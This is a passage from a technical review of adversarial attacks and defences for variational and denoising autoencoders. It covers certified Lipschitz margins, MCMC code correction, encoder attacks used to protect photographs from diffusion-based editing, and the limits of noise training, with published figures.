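where z is a random code for the clean image, z_δ is an independent random code for the attacked one, and g is the decoder. As before, r is the largest acceptable change in the reconstruction, and the margin R is the L2 radius within which every perturbation meets the condition. Here ε is a probability and not a perturbation budget.

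The proof needs a limit on how much each network can stretch distances. Let a be the Lipschitz constant of the decoder and b that of the encoder's mean, and keep the vector of standard deviations, σ, the same for all images. An attack then moves the mean code by at most b‖δ‖, the sampling noise adds to the distance between the two codes, and the decoder multiplies the total by at most a. Markov's inequality turns this into a margin that holds for every image:

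R ≥ √((1 − ε)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b,

provided the expression under the root is positive. A second formula, based on the chi-squared distribution, sometimes gives a larger margin, and the certificate uses whichever is larger.

The paper's MNIST experiments used r = 8 and ε = 0.5. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1 and both Lipschitz constants equal to 5, the margin is √(0.5 × 2.56 − 0.04)/5, or about 0.22. Spread evenly over an MNIST image, this margin changes each pixel by 0.008. With the second formula and a code of ten numbers, raising ε to 0.95 reduces the margin to about 0.15.

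These guarantees are weak in practice. Turning 64 black pixels white changes a reconstruction by 8, which could be enough to turn one digit into another. With ε = 0.5, the reconstruction may change by more than 8 in almost half of the samples.

To enforce the Lipschitz constants, training repeatedly adjusts each layer's weight matrix so that it doesn't lengthen any vector. The network uses an activation function that sorts values instead of cutting them off, and multiplies each layer's output by a fixed factor. For a three-layer network with a Lipschitz constant of 5, that factor is the cube root of 5, about 1.71.

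The researchers also estimated margins by attacking the VAEs, using the shrinking-radius method of Camuto and colleagues. These estimates tend to be too high and the certified margins too low, so the true margin should lie between them. At the settings above, the certified margins for Lipschitz constants of 5, 7, 10 and 12 are 0.22, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.04. The attack-based estimates exceeded the certified margins in every case plotted, and the researchers concede that their bounds may often be loose.

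Only Lipschitz constants between about 5 and 10 were useful. Smaller constants made the reconstructions too poor, and larger ones left the VAE about as fragile as an ordinary one. The Lipschitz-VAE also had the worst FID of all the models on each of Saseendran and colleagues' datasets. This may be partly because its codes are widely spread, so that codes drawn from the prior are unlike those the decoder was trained on. Increasing the KL weight reduces this spread.

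### Correcting the code after an attack

Kuzina and colleagues' 2022 defence needs no retraining. It uses the decoder to check the encoder's estimate of the code, because decoding a wrong code usually reconstructs the attacked image poorly.

If an attacker changes each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by 0.1, and the correct code reproduces the original exactly, the squared distance between the altered image and that reconstruction is 7.84. If the wrong code produces a digit that differs from the original by having 100 pixels flipped between black and white, its squared distance from the altered image is at least 52. The correct code therefore still fits the altered image much better, and the defender can check this without seeing the original.

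The defence searches for better codes with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a type of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It treats the code as a ball rolling over a landscape of height

U(z) = −log p(xₐ|z) − log p(z),

where xₐ is the received image. The low ground consists of codes that explain the image well and are likely under the prior. The procedure is:

1. Sample a starting code from the encoder.
2. Give the code a random momentum.
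3. Move it in a series of small steps, using the slope of U to update the momentum.
4. Compare the total energy (U plus half the squared momentum) before and after. Keep the new code if the energy fell, and otherwise keep it with a probability that shrinks as the energy rises.
5. Repeat from step 2, then pass the final code to the decoder or classifier.

The tests used 50 images, with ten attacks on each. Each cell below gives the result without the correction, then with it. The similarity columns show results for attacks on the encoder, and the last column shows results for attacks on a classifier that takes the code as input.

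| Dataset and label | Similarity, L∞ 0.1 | Similarity, L∞ 0.2 | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy, L∞ 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.36 → 0.76 | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing type | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% |
| ColorMNIST, digit | 0.36 → 0.96 | 0.19 → 0.90 | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% |
| ColorMNIST, colour | same images | same images | 100% → 100% | 6% → 68% |

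The correction also improved similarity on NVAE, for both MNIST and CelebA, however many levels the attacker targeted. It works much better for reconstructions than for classification. On unattacked inputs, it reduced reconstruction error by 6% to 21% but sharply lowered accuracy in three of the four classification tasks, although Kuzina and colleagues write that the method doesn't reduce performance on these inputs. Accuracy probably dropped because they trained the classifiers on the encoder's mean codes, and the correction moves codes away from those. Training the classifiers on corrected codes might recover some of the lost accuracy.

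In these main tests, the attacker didn't know about the correction. Kuzina and colleagues justify this by noting that the attacker may not have the decoder, but a public compression format would supply one. They also tried an attack that took the correction into account and found it much harder to carry out. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack's search was evidently failing. The experiment included L∞ budgets up to 1, at which the attacker can replace the whole image and a competent attack must succeed, yet the attacked reconstructions remained fairly similar to the clean ones. The cause may be the difficulty of getting useful gradients through a long random procedure.

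Later adaptive attacks, including GRILL's on NVAE, again caused much of the damage that the correction had prevented. Kuzina and colleagues tried between 100 and 1,000 correction steps, and more steps improved reconstructions but slowed inference.

### The methods compared

In the table below, "similarity" is how closely attacked MNIST reconstructions match clean ones. Arrows point from an ordinary VAE's result to the defended model's, unless the cell names another baseline. Only rows with the same budget are directly comparable.

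| Method | What it changes | Measured gain | Measured cost | Hardest test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Weight of the KL penalty | Similarity 0.27 → 0.36 (L2 3) | Reconstruction error up 42% on MNIST | GRILL, about as damaging as standard attacks |
| Total-correlation penalty | Dependence between code coordinates | Similarity 0.27 → 0.38 (L2 3), no consistent gain in other tests | MNIST FID 43.2 → 45.6 | GRILL, up to 13% more damaging than standard attacks |
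| Seatbelt-VAE | Several latent levels, with the penalty on the top one | Attacked SVHN accuracy 15% → 57% | Clean CIFAR-10 accuracy 57% → 48% | Attack on all levels, without a fixed budget |
| Smooth encoder | Encoder trained on attacked images | Similarity 0.27 → 0.60 (L2 3) | MNIST FID 43.2 → 47.3, slow training | Standard attacks, with a collapse beyond the training radius |
| AVAE | Encoder trained on the decoder's images | Similarity 0.27 → 0.65 (L2 3) | MNIST FID 43.2 → 48.5 | Standard attacks |
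| Regularised deterministic autoencoder | No encoder noise, clean and attacked codes tied together | Similarity 0.37 → 0.82 (L2 3), against the same model unhardened | MNIST FID 38.9 → 39.4, against the same model unhardened | Standard attacks |
| Lipschitz-VAE | Steepness of encoder and decoder | Certified L2 margin of 0.22 for r = 8, ε = 0.5 | MNIST FID 43.2 → 59.5 | Proof that covers every attack within the margin |
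| MCMC correction | Code adjusted after encoding | Similarity 0.70 → 0.88 (L∞ 0.1) | Clean MNIST accuracy 90% → 76%, slower inference | Adaptive GRILL attack on a similar defence, up to 102% more damaging than the best baseline |

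## Attacks on the VAE encoders of image generators

The experiments so far mostly used small VAEs trained on images of digits, clothes and faces. Larger VAEs are part of image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which can edit a photograph from a typed instruction. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design.

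A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program adds Gaussian noise to an image in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Doing this on every pixel takes a lot of computation, so a latent diffusion model works on a VAE's code instead. An edit goes like this:

1. The encoder compresses the photograph. Stable Diffusion 1.5 turns a 512 × 512 colour image into a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers at each position, 48 times fewer numbers than the original.
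2. The program adds noise to the code. More noise allows a bigger edit.
3. The diffusion network removes the noise step by step, guided by the text prompt.
4. The decoder turns the result into pixels.

The diffusion network works from the encoder's code rather than the image itself, so an encoding error carries into every later step. It also affects any classifier that relies on such a model to clean its inputs. Training gives the KL penalty very little weight because sharp reconstructions matter most here. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a heavier penalty makes the latent space less sensitive to sampling noise but blurs the images, the same trade-off as in a β-VAE.

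### Protecting a photograph by attacking the encoder

In this setting the "attacker" is often the person in the photograph. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed that people perturb their pictures before posting them, so that anyone who tries to edit them with a generator gets an unrealistic result. Their method, PhotoGuard, solves

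minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_t‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where E is the encoder and z_t is the code of a target image, such as a plain grey square. This is latent matching with a fixed budget. Salman and colleagues used 200 steps of PGD and ε = 16/255, or about 0.063, which is nine times the budget that fooled GoogLeNet.

They also tried a more compute-intensive attack, which pushes the generator's final output towards the target image. This requires gradients through the repeated denoising steps. The full calculation didn't fit on a GPU with 40 GB of memory, so they used only a few of the steps.

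The evaluation compared 60 edits of protected images with the same edits of the originals, using FID, where a higher score means better protection. The FID was 83 for random noise of the same strength, 131 for the encoder attack and 168 for the attack on the whole generator. The noise barely changed the edits, so 83 is best read as a baseline for such a small sample. The prompt still influenced the edits after the encoder attack. For a prompt asking for two men at a wedding, the edited picture had visible flaws, but the men still wore wedding suits. The attack on the whole generator, which takes more compute, removed the suits too.

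Other methods protect artists from people who might fine-tune a generator on their pictures to imitate their style. Glaze moves the pictures' codes towards those of a different style. AdvDM instead maximises the diffusion network's error in predicting noise, and Mist combines a similar error term with a target code. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), researchers have concentrated on the encoder because attacking it saves the computation needed for gradients through the diffusion model.

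### Is the encoder the weak part?

Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, argue that even attacks aimed at the diffusion network do their damage through the encoder. Under AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, the largest change in the code could be ten times the largest change in the pixels, with both on a common scale. When they decoded the attacked codes directly, without diffusion, the images already had the blur or false patterns that appeared in the edits.

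They then skipped the encoder and perturbed the code itself, with a budget nearly ten times the one for pixels. The diffusion network's noise predictions stayed reasonable. In a similar small experiment, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on perturbed codes (*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*). The generated images differed little from those decoded directly from the same codes, so the diffusion network added almost no damage. Both results come from gradient searches that found little, and such searches can stall before finding a stronger attack.

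A comparison with generators that have no encoder provides better evidence. Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, attacked the noise prediction of several models with PGD. The table shows the FID of the edited images, which rises when the attack spoils the edits.

| Model | Diffusion runs on | No attack | L∞ 4/255 | L∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Codes | 45 | 113 | 226 |
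| DiT | Codes | 131 | 167 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 86 |

The attack badly damaged both models that work on latent codes and hardly affected the three that work on pixels. The models also differ in training data, architecture and resolution, so the encoder isn't the only possible cause.

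*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) seems to contradict this. It attacked one component of the generator at a time, pushing that component's output as far from normal as possible with a budget of 0.1 and 15 steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, attacking the encoder disrupted edits no more than Gaussian noise did, as measured by the structural similarity between edits of the attacked and clean images. The similarity was 0.23 for the encoder attack, 0.20 for Gaussian noise, and 0.08 for an attack on a set of layers in the diffusion network.

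But these perturbations were changes to pixels, so the ones aimed at the diffusion network also passed through the encoder. They could exploit the encoder's sensitivity while being optimized for the code changes that would do most harm later. The encoder attack wasn't optimized for that later harm, so it may have changed the code in harmless ways. PhotoGuard's attack on the whole generator likewise beat its encoder attack. The encoder can therefore be the part that amplifies the perturbation even if its output isn't the best target. Which attack is stronger also varies between models. On InstructPix2Pix, a generator trained to follow editing instructions, the encoder attack did more damage than the one on the diffusion network.

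In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how far protective perturbations move the code. They applied nine protection methods to four face photographs from each of two datasets, with a budget of 16/255, and compared the results with Gaussian noise clipped to the same budget. Every method changed the code more, on average, than the noise did.

The Gaussian noise and the adversarial perturbations were matched only in their largest allowed change per pixel. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to this budget has a root-mean-square change of about 0.72 times the budget after clipping, while an attack can change every pixel by the full amount. The adversarial perturbations could therefore be up to 39% larger in L2 norm. This difference, rather than a better choice of direction, may account for part of the extra movement.

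Peng and colleagues also tested whether the diffusion network fails to learn from the distorted codes. They fine-tuned a generator on a single image until it reproduced that image, then compared the generated code with the one it had trained on. The two matched about as closely for protected images as for clean ones, with all nine protection methods and both ways of fine-tuning. The network therefore seems to learn the distorted codes accurately, though the test used only one face.

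### The mean and the variance

A code can move much further than it would under random noise and still resemble the original. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VOID*, found that codes of protected images kept an average cosine similarity of about 0.65 to the original codes, with a budget of 8/255. They attribute this to the part of the encoder that outputs the mean, and support the claim with estimates of how steeply each output of five encoders responds to the image:

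| Encoder | Lipschitz constant, mean | Lipschitz constant, variance branch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.67 | 5.59 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 (D16) | 0.88 | 12.76 | 14.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.63 | 6.10 | 9.6 |
| SDXL | 0.86 | 3.95 | 4.6 |
| SDXL, EQ-VAE version | 0.87 | 3.91 | 4.5 |

All the constants for the mean are below 1, which Qiu and colleagues interpret as the encoder shrinking perturbations. This may be compatible with codes changing ten times as much as the pixels if the constants refer to L2 lengths, because the code has 48 times fewer numbers than the image. A change of the same L2 length is therefore √48, or about 6.9, times as large per number in the code. With a constant of 0.67, a typical number in the code could change about 4.6 times as much as a typical pixel value, and the largest changes could be bigger.

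The ratios also need careful interpretation, because these encoders output log σ² and convert it to σ. If the estimates describe log σ², a large constant doesn't necessarily mean much extra noise in the code. Raising log σ² by 1 multiplies σ by about 1.65, so a σ of 0.001 rises only to 0.00165.

Qiu and colleagues tested the variance branch more directly with an attack that maximises the sum of σ over the whole code. This makes the sampling step add so much noise that little of the original image survives. This attack alone gave an average edit FID of 366. Their full method, VOID, also weakens the influence of the prompt and confines the perturbation to textured areas, where people are less likely to see it. In a broad comparison, VOID had an average FID of 365, compared with 113 for the best of 24 earlier protections.

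Camuto and colleagues found the opposite on small VAEs, where most of the damage came through the mean. The KL penalty may explain the difference. In a small VAE with the usual penalty, the decoder trains on noisy codes and learns to tolerate them. In an image generator, the light penalty lets σ shrink almost to zero, so the decoder trains with little noise and an attack has a lot of room to raise σ. This explanation is a guess, and the results for VOID don't settle it, because a perturbation that raises σ can also shift the mean. Repeating Camuto and colleagues' experiment on a Stable Diffusion encoder would test it properly.

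The finding also does not apply to every autoencoder. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* describes autoencoders with a fixed variance, whose encoders output only the mean and so have no variance branch to attack.

### SRL-VAE

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, tried to make Stable Diffusion's encoder robust without retraining the rest of the generator. Their method, SRL-VAE, fine-tunes the encoder and leaves the decoder as it was. For each training image x:

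1. Ten steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255, find a perturbed image x′ whose reconstruction differs as much as possible from x.
2. The encoder's weights change so that the reconstruction of x′ comes closer to the clean x.
3. A further term, the originality loss, keeps the encoder's output for the clean image close to that of the original encoder.

The originality loss is ‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖log σ² − log σ₀²‖², where μ₀ and σ₀ come from the original encoder. Without it, the codes could drift away from those the diffusion network can use. SRL-VAE is trained to reconstruct the clean image from the perturbed one, whereas the smooth encoder of Cemgil and colleagues was not trained to reconstruct its perturbed images. SRL-VAE is therefore in effect a denoising autoencoder trained on worst-case corruption instead of random noise.

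Lee and colleagues trained on 100,000 images for 5,000 steps. They then edited images protected by PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze, and compared the results with edits of the unprotected images using FID, where a lower score means a more robust encoder.

| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221 | 68 |
| Mist | 146 | 61 |
| Glaze | 86 | 57 |

SRL-VAE's encoder also resisted Nightshade, which perturbs training pictures so that a generator learns to draw the wrong thing, such as a car when the prompt asks for a cake. It did so even at a perturbation budget of 15/255, nearly twice the budget used in training. But these tests only measure resistance to existing protection tools. A white-box attacker would compute new perturbations against SRL-VAE itself, which is a harder test.

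Image quality changed little. On COCO photographs, the reconstructions' FID improved from 8.8 to 7.9 and their pixel error fell, but their perceptual difference from the originals rose from 0.14 to 0.15. Results on ImageNet were similar. The baseline was the original encoder, not one fine-tuned for as long on clean images, so the gains may come more from the additional training than from the perturbations.

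The originality loss limits robustness. Reducing its weight from 0.01 to 0.001 improved reconstructions of PhotoGuard images, lowering their FID from 28 to 20. Removing the loss reduced the pixel error on clean images but raised their FID to 15.5, worse than with the original encoder. Lee and colleagues chose 0.01 to protect clean image quality.

### A robust encoder weakens image protection

The poisoning and PhotoGuard's protection both depend on the encoder representing an image incorrectly, so an encoder that represents it correctly defeats both. The fall from 221 to 68 therefore helps people whose training data may contain poisoned images, but it also leaves people who relied on PhotoGuard less protected.

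Protection can also fail when a newer generator has a different encoder, even if no one tries to defeat it. In *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) computed encoder attacks on InstructPix2Pix and tested them on other generators. Perceptual differences between edits of protected and unprotected images were 0.38 on InstructPix2Pix, 0.44 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.32 on Stable Diffusion 3. The first two share an encoder, while Stable Diffusion 3 has a new one. These scores also depend on how strongly each generator edits, and the comparison has no random-noise baseline, so the drop on Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't measure the encoder's effect alone.

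Qiu and colleagues did include such a baseline. They computed protections on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on two newer generators, FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 Klein. Random noise gave edit FIDs of 8 and 11. ACE, one of the strongest earlier protections, gave 12 and 7, so it was hardly better than noise. VOID gave 105 and 87, so it kept some effect, but far less than on Stable Diffusion models, where it scored around 300 or more.

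*MIRAGE* reports that most of the strongest image editors are available only through an interface that hides the model, so the owner of a photograph may not be able to compute a perturbation for the right encoder. The perturbation also can't be updated once the photograph is public, so it may not work on later generators. In 2023, Salman and colleagues argued that solving this problem requires the developers' cooperation. They proposed that developers offer a protection service and train each new generator to respond to the perturbations already in circulation.

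## What denoising training does and does not protect against

SRL-VAE runs ten steps of PGD on every training image to find a damaging perturbation. An ordinary denoising autoencoder only needs random noise, which takes almost no computation to produce. How well training with random noise protects a network depends on how much noise is used and on what the attacker wants to change.

### The original rationale

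Vincent and colleagues proposed denoising training in 2008 as a way to learn good features, not as a defence against attackers. They hypothesised that good features would give a partly destroyed input almost the same code as the intact one. They reasoned that the useful structure in an image involves many pixels at once, so a network should be able to recover it from some of them, much as people recognise a half-hidden object.

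In 2010, Vincent and colleagues also described denoising geometrically. Natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Random corruption usually moves an image off this surface, and the DAE learns to move it back, with larger steps for images that are further away.

But the DAE moves a corrupted image towards plausible images in general, not necessarily towards the original. If an attacker pushes a 4 far enough towards a 9, a perfect DAE will turn it into a cleaner 9. The training loss also compares only the reconstruction with the clean image, not the stability of the code, so the code can change as long as the decoder compensates.

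Masking noise, which Vincent and colleagues used most, is very unlike an L∞ attack. It erases some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged, so the network can learn to rely on those, whereas an L∞ attack can change every pixel slightly.

Features that tolerate masking can still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) tested classifiers fine-tuned from masked autoencoders. Their accuracy was 11.9% lower under PGD than that of a classifier trained with labels from the start, and 4.5% lower under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Classifiers based on BEiT and PeCo were more robust than those based on masked autoencoders. BEiT and PeCo also learn by filling in hidden patches, but they predict discrete tokens instead of pixels, so masking alone can't explain the lower robustness.

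### How the best denoiser relates to density

With Gaussian noise, there is an exact formula for what a perfect DAE would do. Let x be a clean image from the data distribution p(x), and let y be x plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each pixel. The density of the noisy images is the data density blurred by the noise:

p_σ(y) = ∫ N(y; x, σ²I) p(x) dx.

The formula follows in four steps:

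1. Under squared error, the best output for y is the average of the clean images that could have produced it, weighted by their probability: r(y) = E[x|y].
2. Differentiating the Gaussian N(y; x, σ²I) with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ², so ∇p_σ(y) = ∫ ((x − y)/σ²) N(y; x, σ²I) p(x) dx.
3. Divide both sides by p_σ(y). The left side becomes ∇log p_σ(y). By Bayes' rule, the right side becomes (E[x|y] − y)/σ².
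4. Rearrange to get r(y) = y + σ² ∇log p_σ(y).

The denoiser's correction, r(y) − y, is therefore σ² times the gradient of the log-density of the noised data, which statisticians call the score. *Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) gives a similar proof and traces the result, often called Tweedie's formula, to Miyasawa in 1961. The formula holds for any data distribution, even one made of isolated points (*Nonasymptotic Convergence Rates for Plug-and-Play Methods With MMSE Denoisers*, 2025).

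In 2011, Pascal Vincent showed that minimising the denoising error is equivalent to fitting (r(y) − y)/σ² to the score of the noised data, a method now known as denoising score matching. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) proved that as the noise shrinks, the correction r(y) − y approaches σ² times the score of the clean density.

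The formula holds in a one-dimensional example. If the data follow N(0, 1) and the noise has variance 0.25, the noisy data follow N(0, 1.25), whose score is −y/1.25 = −0.8y. The correction is 0.25 × (−0.8y) = −0.2y, so r(y) = 0.8y. Linear regression of x on y gives the same slope, 1/1.25. Using the clean density's score instead would give 0.75y, which is slightly wrong because a noise variance of 0.25 isn't small enough for the approximation.

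The best denoiser for Gaussian data suppresses changes that would be unusual in the data but lets through most of any change that resembles ordinary variation. If the data have variance v in some direction and the training noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the denoiser multiplies changes in that direction by v/(v + σ²). With σ² = 0.25, the factor is about 0.04 for v = 0.01 but 0.8 for v = 1, so the denoiser removes only a fifth of a perturbation in the higher-variance direction.

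Even a perfect denoiser can amplify a perturbation. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, −1 and 1, again with σ² = 0.25. The best denoiser is then r(y) = tanh(4y). It is very robust near clean data, where moving the input from 1 to 0.9 leaves the output above 0.99. But it is fragile where the input is ambiguous. At y = 0, halfway between the two points, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.38.

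Real networks only approximate the best denoiser, and mainly on inputs like their noisy training images. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (2026) tested how closely one network's correction resembled a true score, which is the gradient of a log-density. A true score always has a symmetric Jacobian, but this network's correction had one with a relative asymmetry of 0.93, about 2,400 times that of a symmetric blur used as a control. The correction is therefore not the exact score of any density, although it may still be a useful local estimate. An attacker can look for inputs where the estimate is poor.

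### Noise training penalises the average slope

Alain and Bengio also showed how small noise affects the network's sensitivity. If J is the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction function r, a small noise vector η changes the output by about Jη, whose expected squared length is σ²‖J‖²_F. When reconstructions are close to the clean images, the training loss is approximately

E[‖r(x) − x‖² + σ²‖J‖²_F].

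Denoising training therefore has a contractive effect, meaning the reconstruction responds less to changes in the input. The first term limits this effect because the network still has to respond to the differences between real images.

The penalty on the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm, ‖J‖²_F, averages sensitivity over all input directions, but an attacker can choose the most sensitive one. Suppose one reconstruction function on 784-pixel images scales every input direction by 0.1, and another scales a single direction by 2.8 and all others by 0. Both have ‖J‖²_F = 7.84, so they get the same penalty, and random noise of length 1 typically moves either output by about 0.1. An attack of length 1 also moves the first function's output by 0.1, but it can move the second's by 2.8.

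The penalty from denoising training also averages over training images, so a steep slope near one unusual image adds little to it. It applies to the encoder and decoder together, so it doesn't directly limit how far the code moves when the input changes, whereas a contractive autoencoder penalises the encoder's Jacobian.

### Why random noise misses the worst case

Random noise tests a network much less severely than an attack of the same size, as shown by the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples. With 784 equal weights, an L∞ attacker limited to ε shifts the sum 28 times as far as random changes of ±ε typically do. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values.

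Longer training wouldn't solve this. Random ±ε noise has less than a 1 in 10⁴² chance of producing even half of the attacker's shift on the 784-pixel image, so in practice training will never include such a case.

Stronger noise could help, but the amount needed depends on the norm used to limit the attack. Matching an L∞ attack with ε = 0.1 would take noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 per pixel, nearly three times the full range from black to white, while a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough to match an attack with an L2 budget of 0.1. Noise training is therefore a more realistic defence against small L2 attacks than against L∞ attacks.

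Goodfellow and colleagues tested noise training on an MNIST classifier. They attacked each network with FGSM at ε = 0.25 and limited the training noise to the same size per pixel.

| Training | Error on adversarial examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random +ε or −ε in each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise from −ε to ε in each pixel | 90.4% | 97.8% |
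| Adversarial examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training with random noise made almost no difference. The 17.9% figure may overstate the benefit of adversarial training, because the test used the same single-step attack as the training. This doesn't change the conclusion about random noise, because the noise-trained networks failed even against this weak attack.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured how much distortion it took to fool a network instead of fixing the budget, and found a small benefit. Adding Gaussian noise to the training inputs of a small MNIST classifier raised the average distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, and adding noise to the hidden layers as well raised it to 0.099. A contractive penalty on each layer raised it to 0.102, or to 0.108 when combined with input noise. The attacker needed 9% to 24% more distortion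 across these methods.

### Attacks on a denoiser's own output

These experiments tested classifiers, but an attacker may instead want to spoil the image a DAE outputs. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked DnCNN, a denoiser with 20 convolutional layers. DnCNN has no compressed code, so it isn't strictly an autoencoder, but like a DAE, it is trained to recover clean images from noisy copies.

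The ObsAtk attack resembles a maximum-damage attack with an L2 budget, but it starts from an image that already contains random noise and pushes the output away from the clean image. At each of its five steps, it also subtracts the perturbation's average value from every pixel, so the attack can't succeed just by making the picture brighter or darker.

They reduced the random noise so that, with the perturbation added, the total was no larger than in the control images, which had only Gaussian noise. The table shows the results on 68 greyscale images. Noise levels and budgets are root-mean-square changes per pixel. Scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR) in decibels. Higher is better, and a fall of 3 dB means the squared error roughly doubles.

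| Training | Total noise | Gaussian noise only | With attack, 5/255 | With attack, 7/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 15/255 | 31.7 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| Random noise | 25/255 | 29.2 | 24.3 | 23.1 |
| Random noise and attacks | 15/255 | 31.4 | 28.3 | 27.3 |
| Random noise and attacks | 25/255 | 28.9 | 26.4 | 25.3 |

At the lower noise level, the stronger attack multiplied the ordinary denoiser's squared error by about 3.6. The denoiser may have left the image worse than the attacked input. If the perturbation was unrelated to the random noise already present, the input had a PSNR of about 27.6 dB, higher than the output's 26.1 dB. If the perturbation and the noise were perfectly aligned, the input's PSNR was 24.6 dB, and the denoiser still improved the image slightly.

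The bottom two rows show hybrid adversarial training, which also penalises differences between the outputs for noisy images and for their attacked versions. It recovered 1.3 to 2.2 dB under the stronger attack and lost about 0.3 dB on ordinary noise. On smartphone photographs with real camera noise, a denoiser trained this way on synthetic noise scored 33.4 dB, compared with 27.2 dB after ordinary training and 33.5 dB after training on real noisy photographs. Ordinary noise training can therefore fail on unfamiliar noise even without an attacker.

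Denoisers seem much harder to attack when the input is clean. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (2023) reports that perturbations added directly to clean images had little adversarial effect. This may be because a denoiser mostly copies an input in which it detects no noise, so a small perturbation stays small.

The same paper reports that BM3D, a denoiser that doesn't use a neural network, resisted these attacks. But the researchers computed the perturbations against DnCNN, so they tested whether the attack transfers to BM3D, not how well BM3D would withstand an attack designed for it.

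### When random noise works as well as adversarial training

*Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) makes the best case for noise training. Jittering adds extra Gaussian noise to the network's inputs during training. For a simple linear model, the paper proves that jittering produces the denoiser with the lowest possible worst-case error under an L2 attack, provided the noise level suits the attack budget.

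In their model, clean signals lie in a flat subspace of the input space, a simplified version of the image manifold. The best denoiser projects the input onto this subspace and shrinks the result towards zero. Suppose the average squared length is 1 for the signal and 0.16 for the ordinary noise within the subspace, and the attacker can change the input by an L2 distance of at most 0.3. Without the attacker, the best denoiser multiplies the projected input by 1/1.16, or 0.86. With the attacker, the best factor is 0.76. Jittering gives the same factor if it adds noise with an average squared length of 0.152 within the subspace, because 1/(1 + 0.16 + 0.152) is also 0.76.

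The proof depends on the denoiser treating every direction in the subspace alike. An attacker then has no especially sensitive direction to exploit, so reducing the average sensitivity also reduces the worst-case sensitivity. Tasks such as removing blur require a network to amplify some directions more than others, and Krainovic and colleagues found that jittering was usually slightly worse than the best possible method for such tasks.

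The result also requires much more noise than Goodfellow and colleagues used. If the subspace has 20 dimensions and the image has 784 pixels, the extra noise in the example has a length of about 2.4, eight times that of the attack. In Goodfellow and colleagues' controls, the length of the noise was at most that of the attack, and the attacker had an L∞ budget. The two results therefore don't contradict each other.

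Krainovic and colleagues then trained U-nets, a type of convolutional network, on 34,000 natural images. For removing Gaussian noise, jittering gave about the same worst-case error as adversarial training and took roughly as much computation as ordinary training. Jittering also helped with removing blur and reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, but less than adversarial training did. When larger perturbations were allowed, it tended to make images smoother.

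Matching adversarial training doesn't mean that the attack does little harm. In the linear example, the formulas give these squared errors:

| Denoiser | Without attack | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for ordinary noise | 0.138 | 0.397 |
| Best for the worst case, or jittered | 0.150 | 0.379 |

The attack multiplies the jittered denoiser's error by about 2.5. The best defence reduces the worst-case error by only about 5%, because a denoiser that has to preserve the signal can't remove a perturbation that looks like signal.

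Yan and colleagues got larger gains from adversarial training, but they trained their ordinary denoisers on a general range of noise levels, without extra noise chosen to suit the attack. A direct test would tune the noise level for DnCNN and then attack it with ObsAtk.

### The missing comparison between autoencoders

No published experiment seems to have compared attacks on the reconstructions of a DAE, a plain autoencoder and a VAE with the same architecture and budget. Tabacof and colleagues compared VAEs with ordinary autoencoders but not with DAEs. In Lu and Chen's results, "DAE" stands for deterministic, not denoising, autoencoder. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attacked a masked autoencoder, but not the same network trained without masking.

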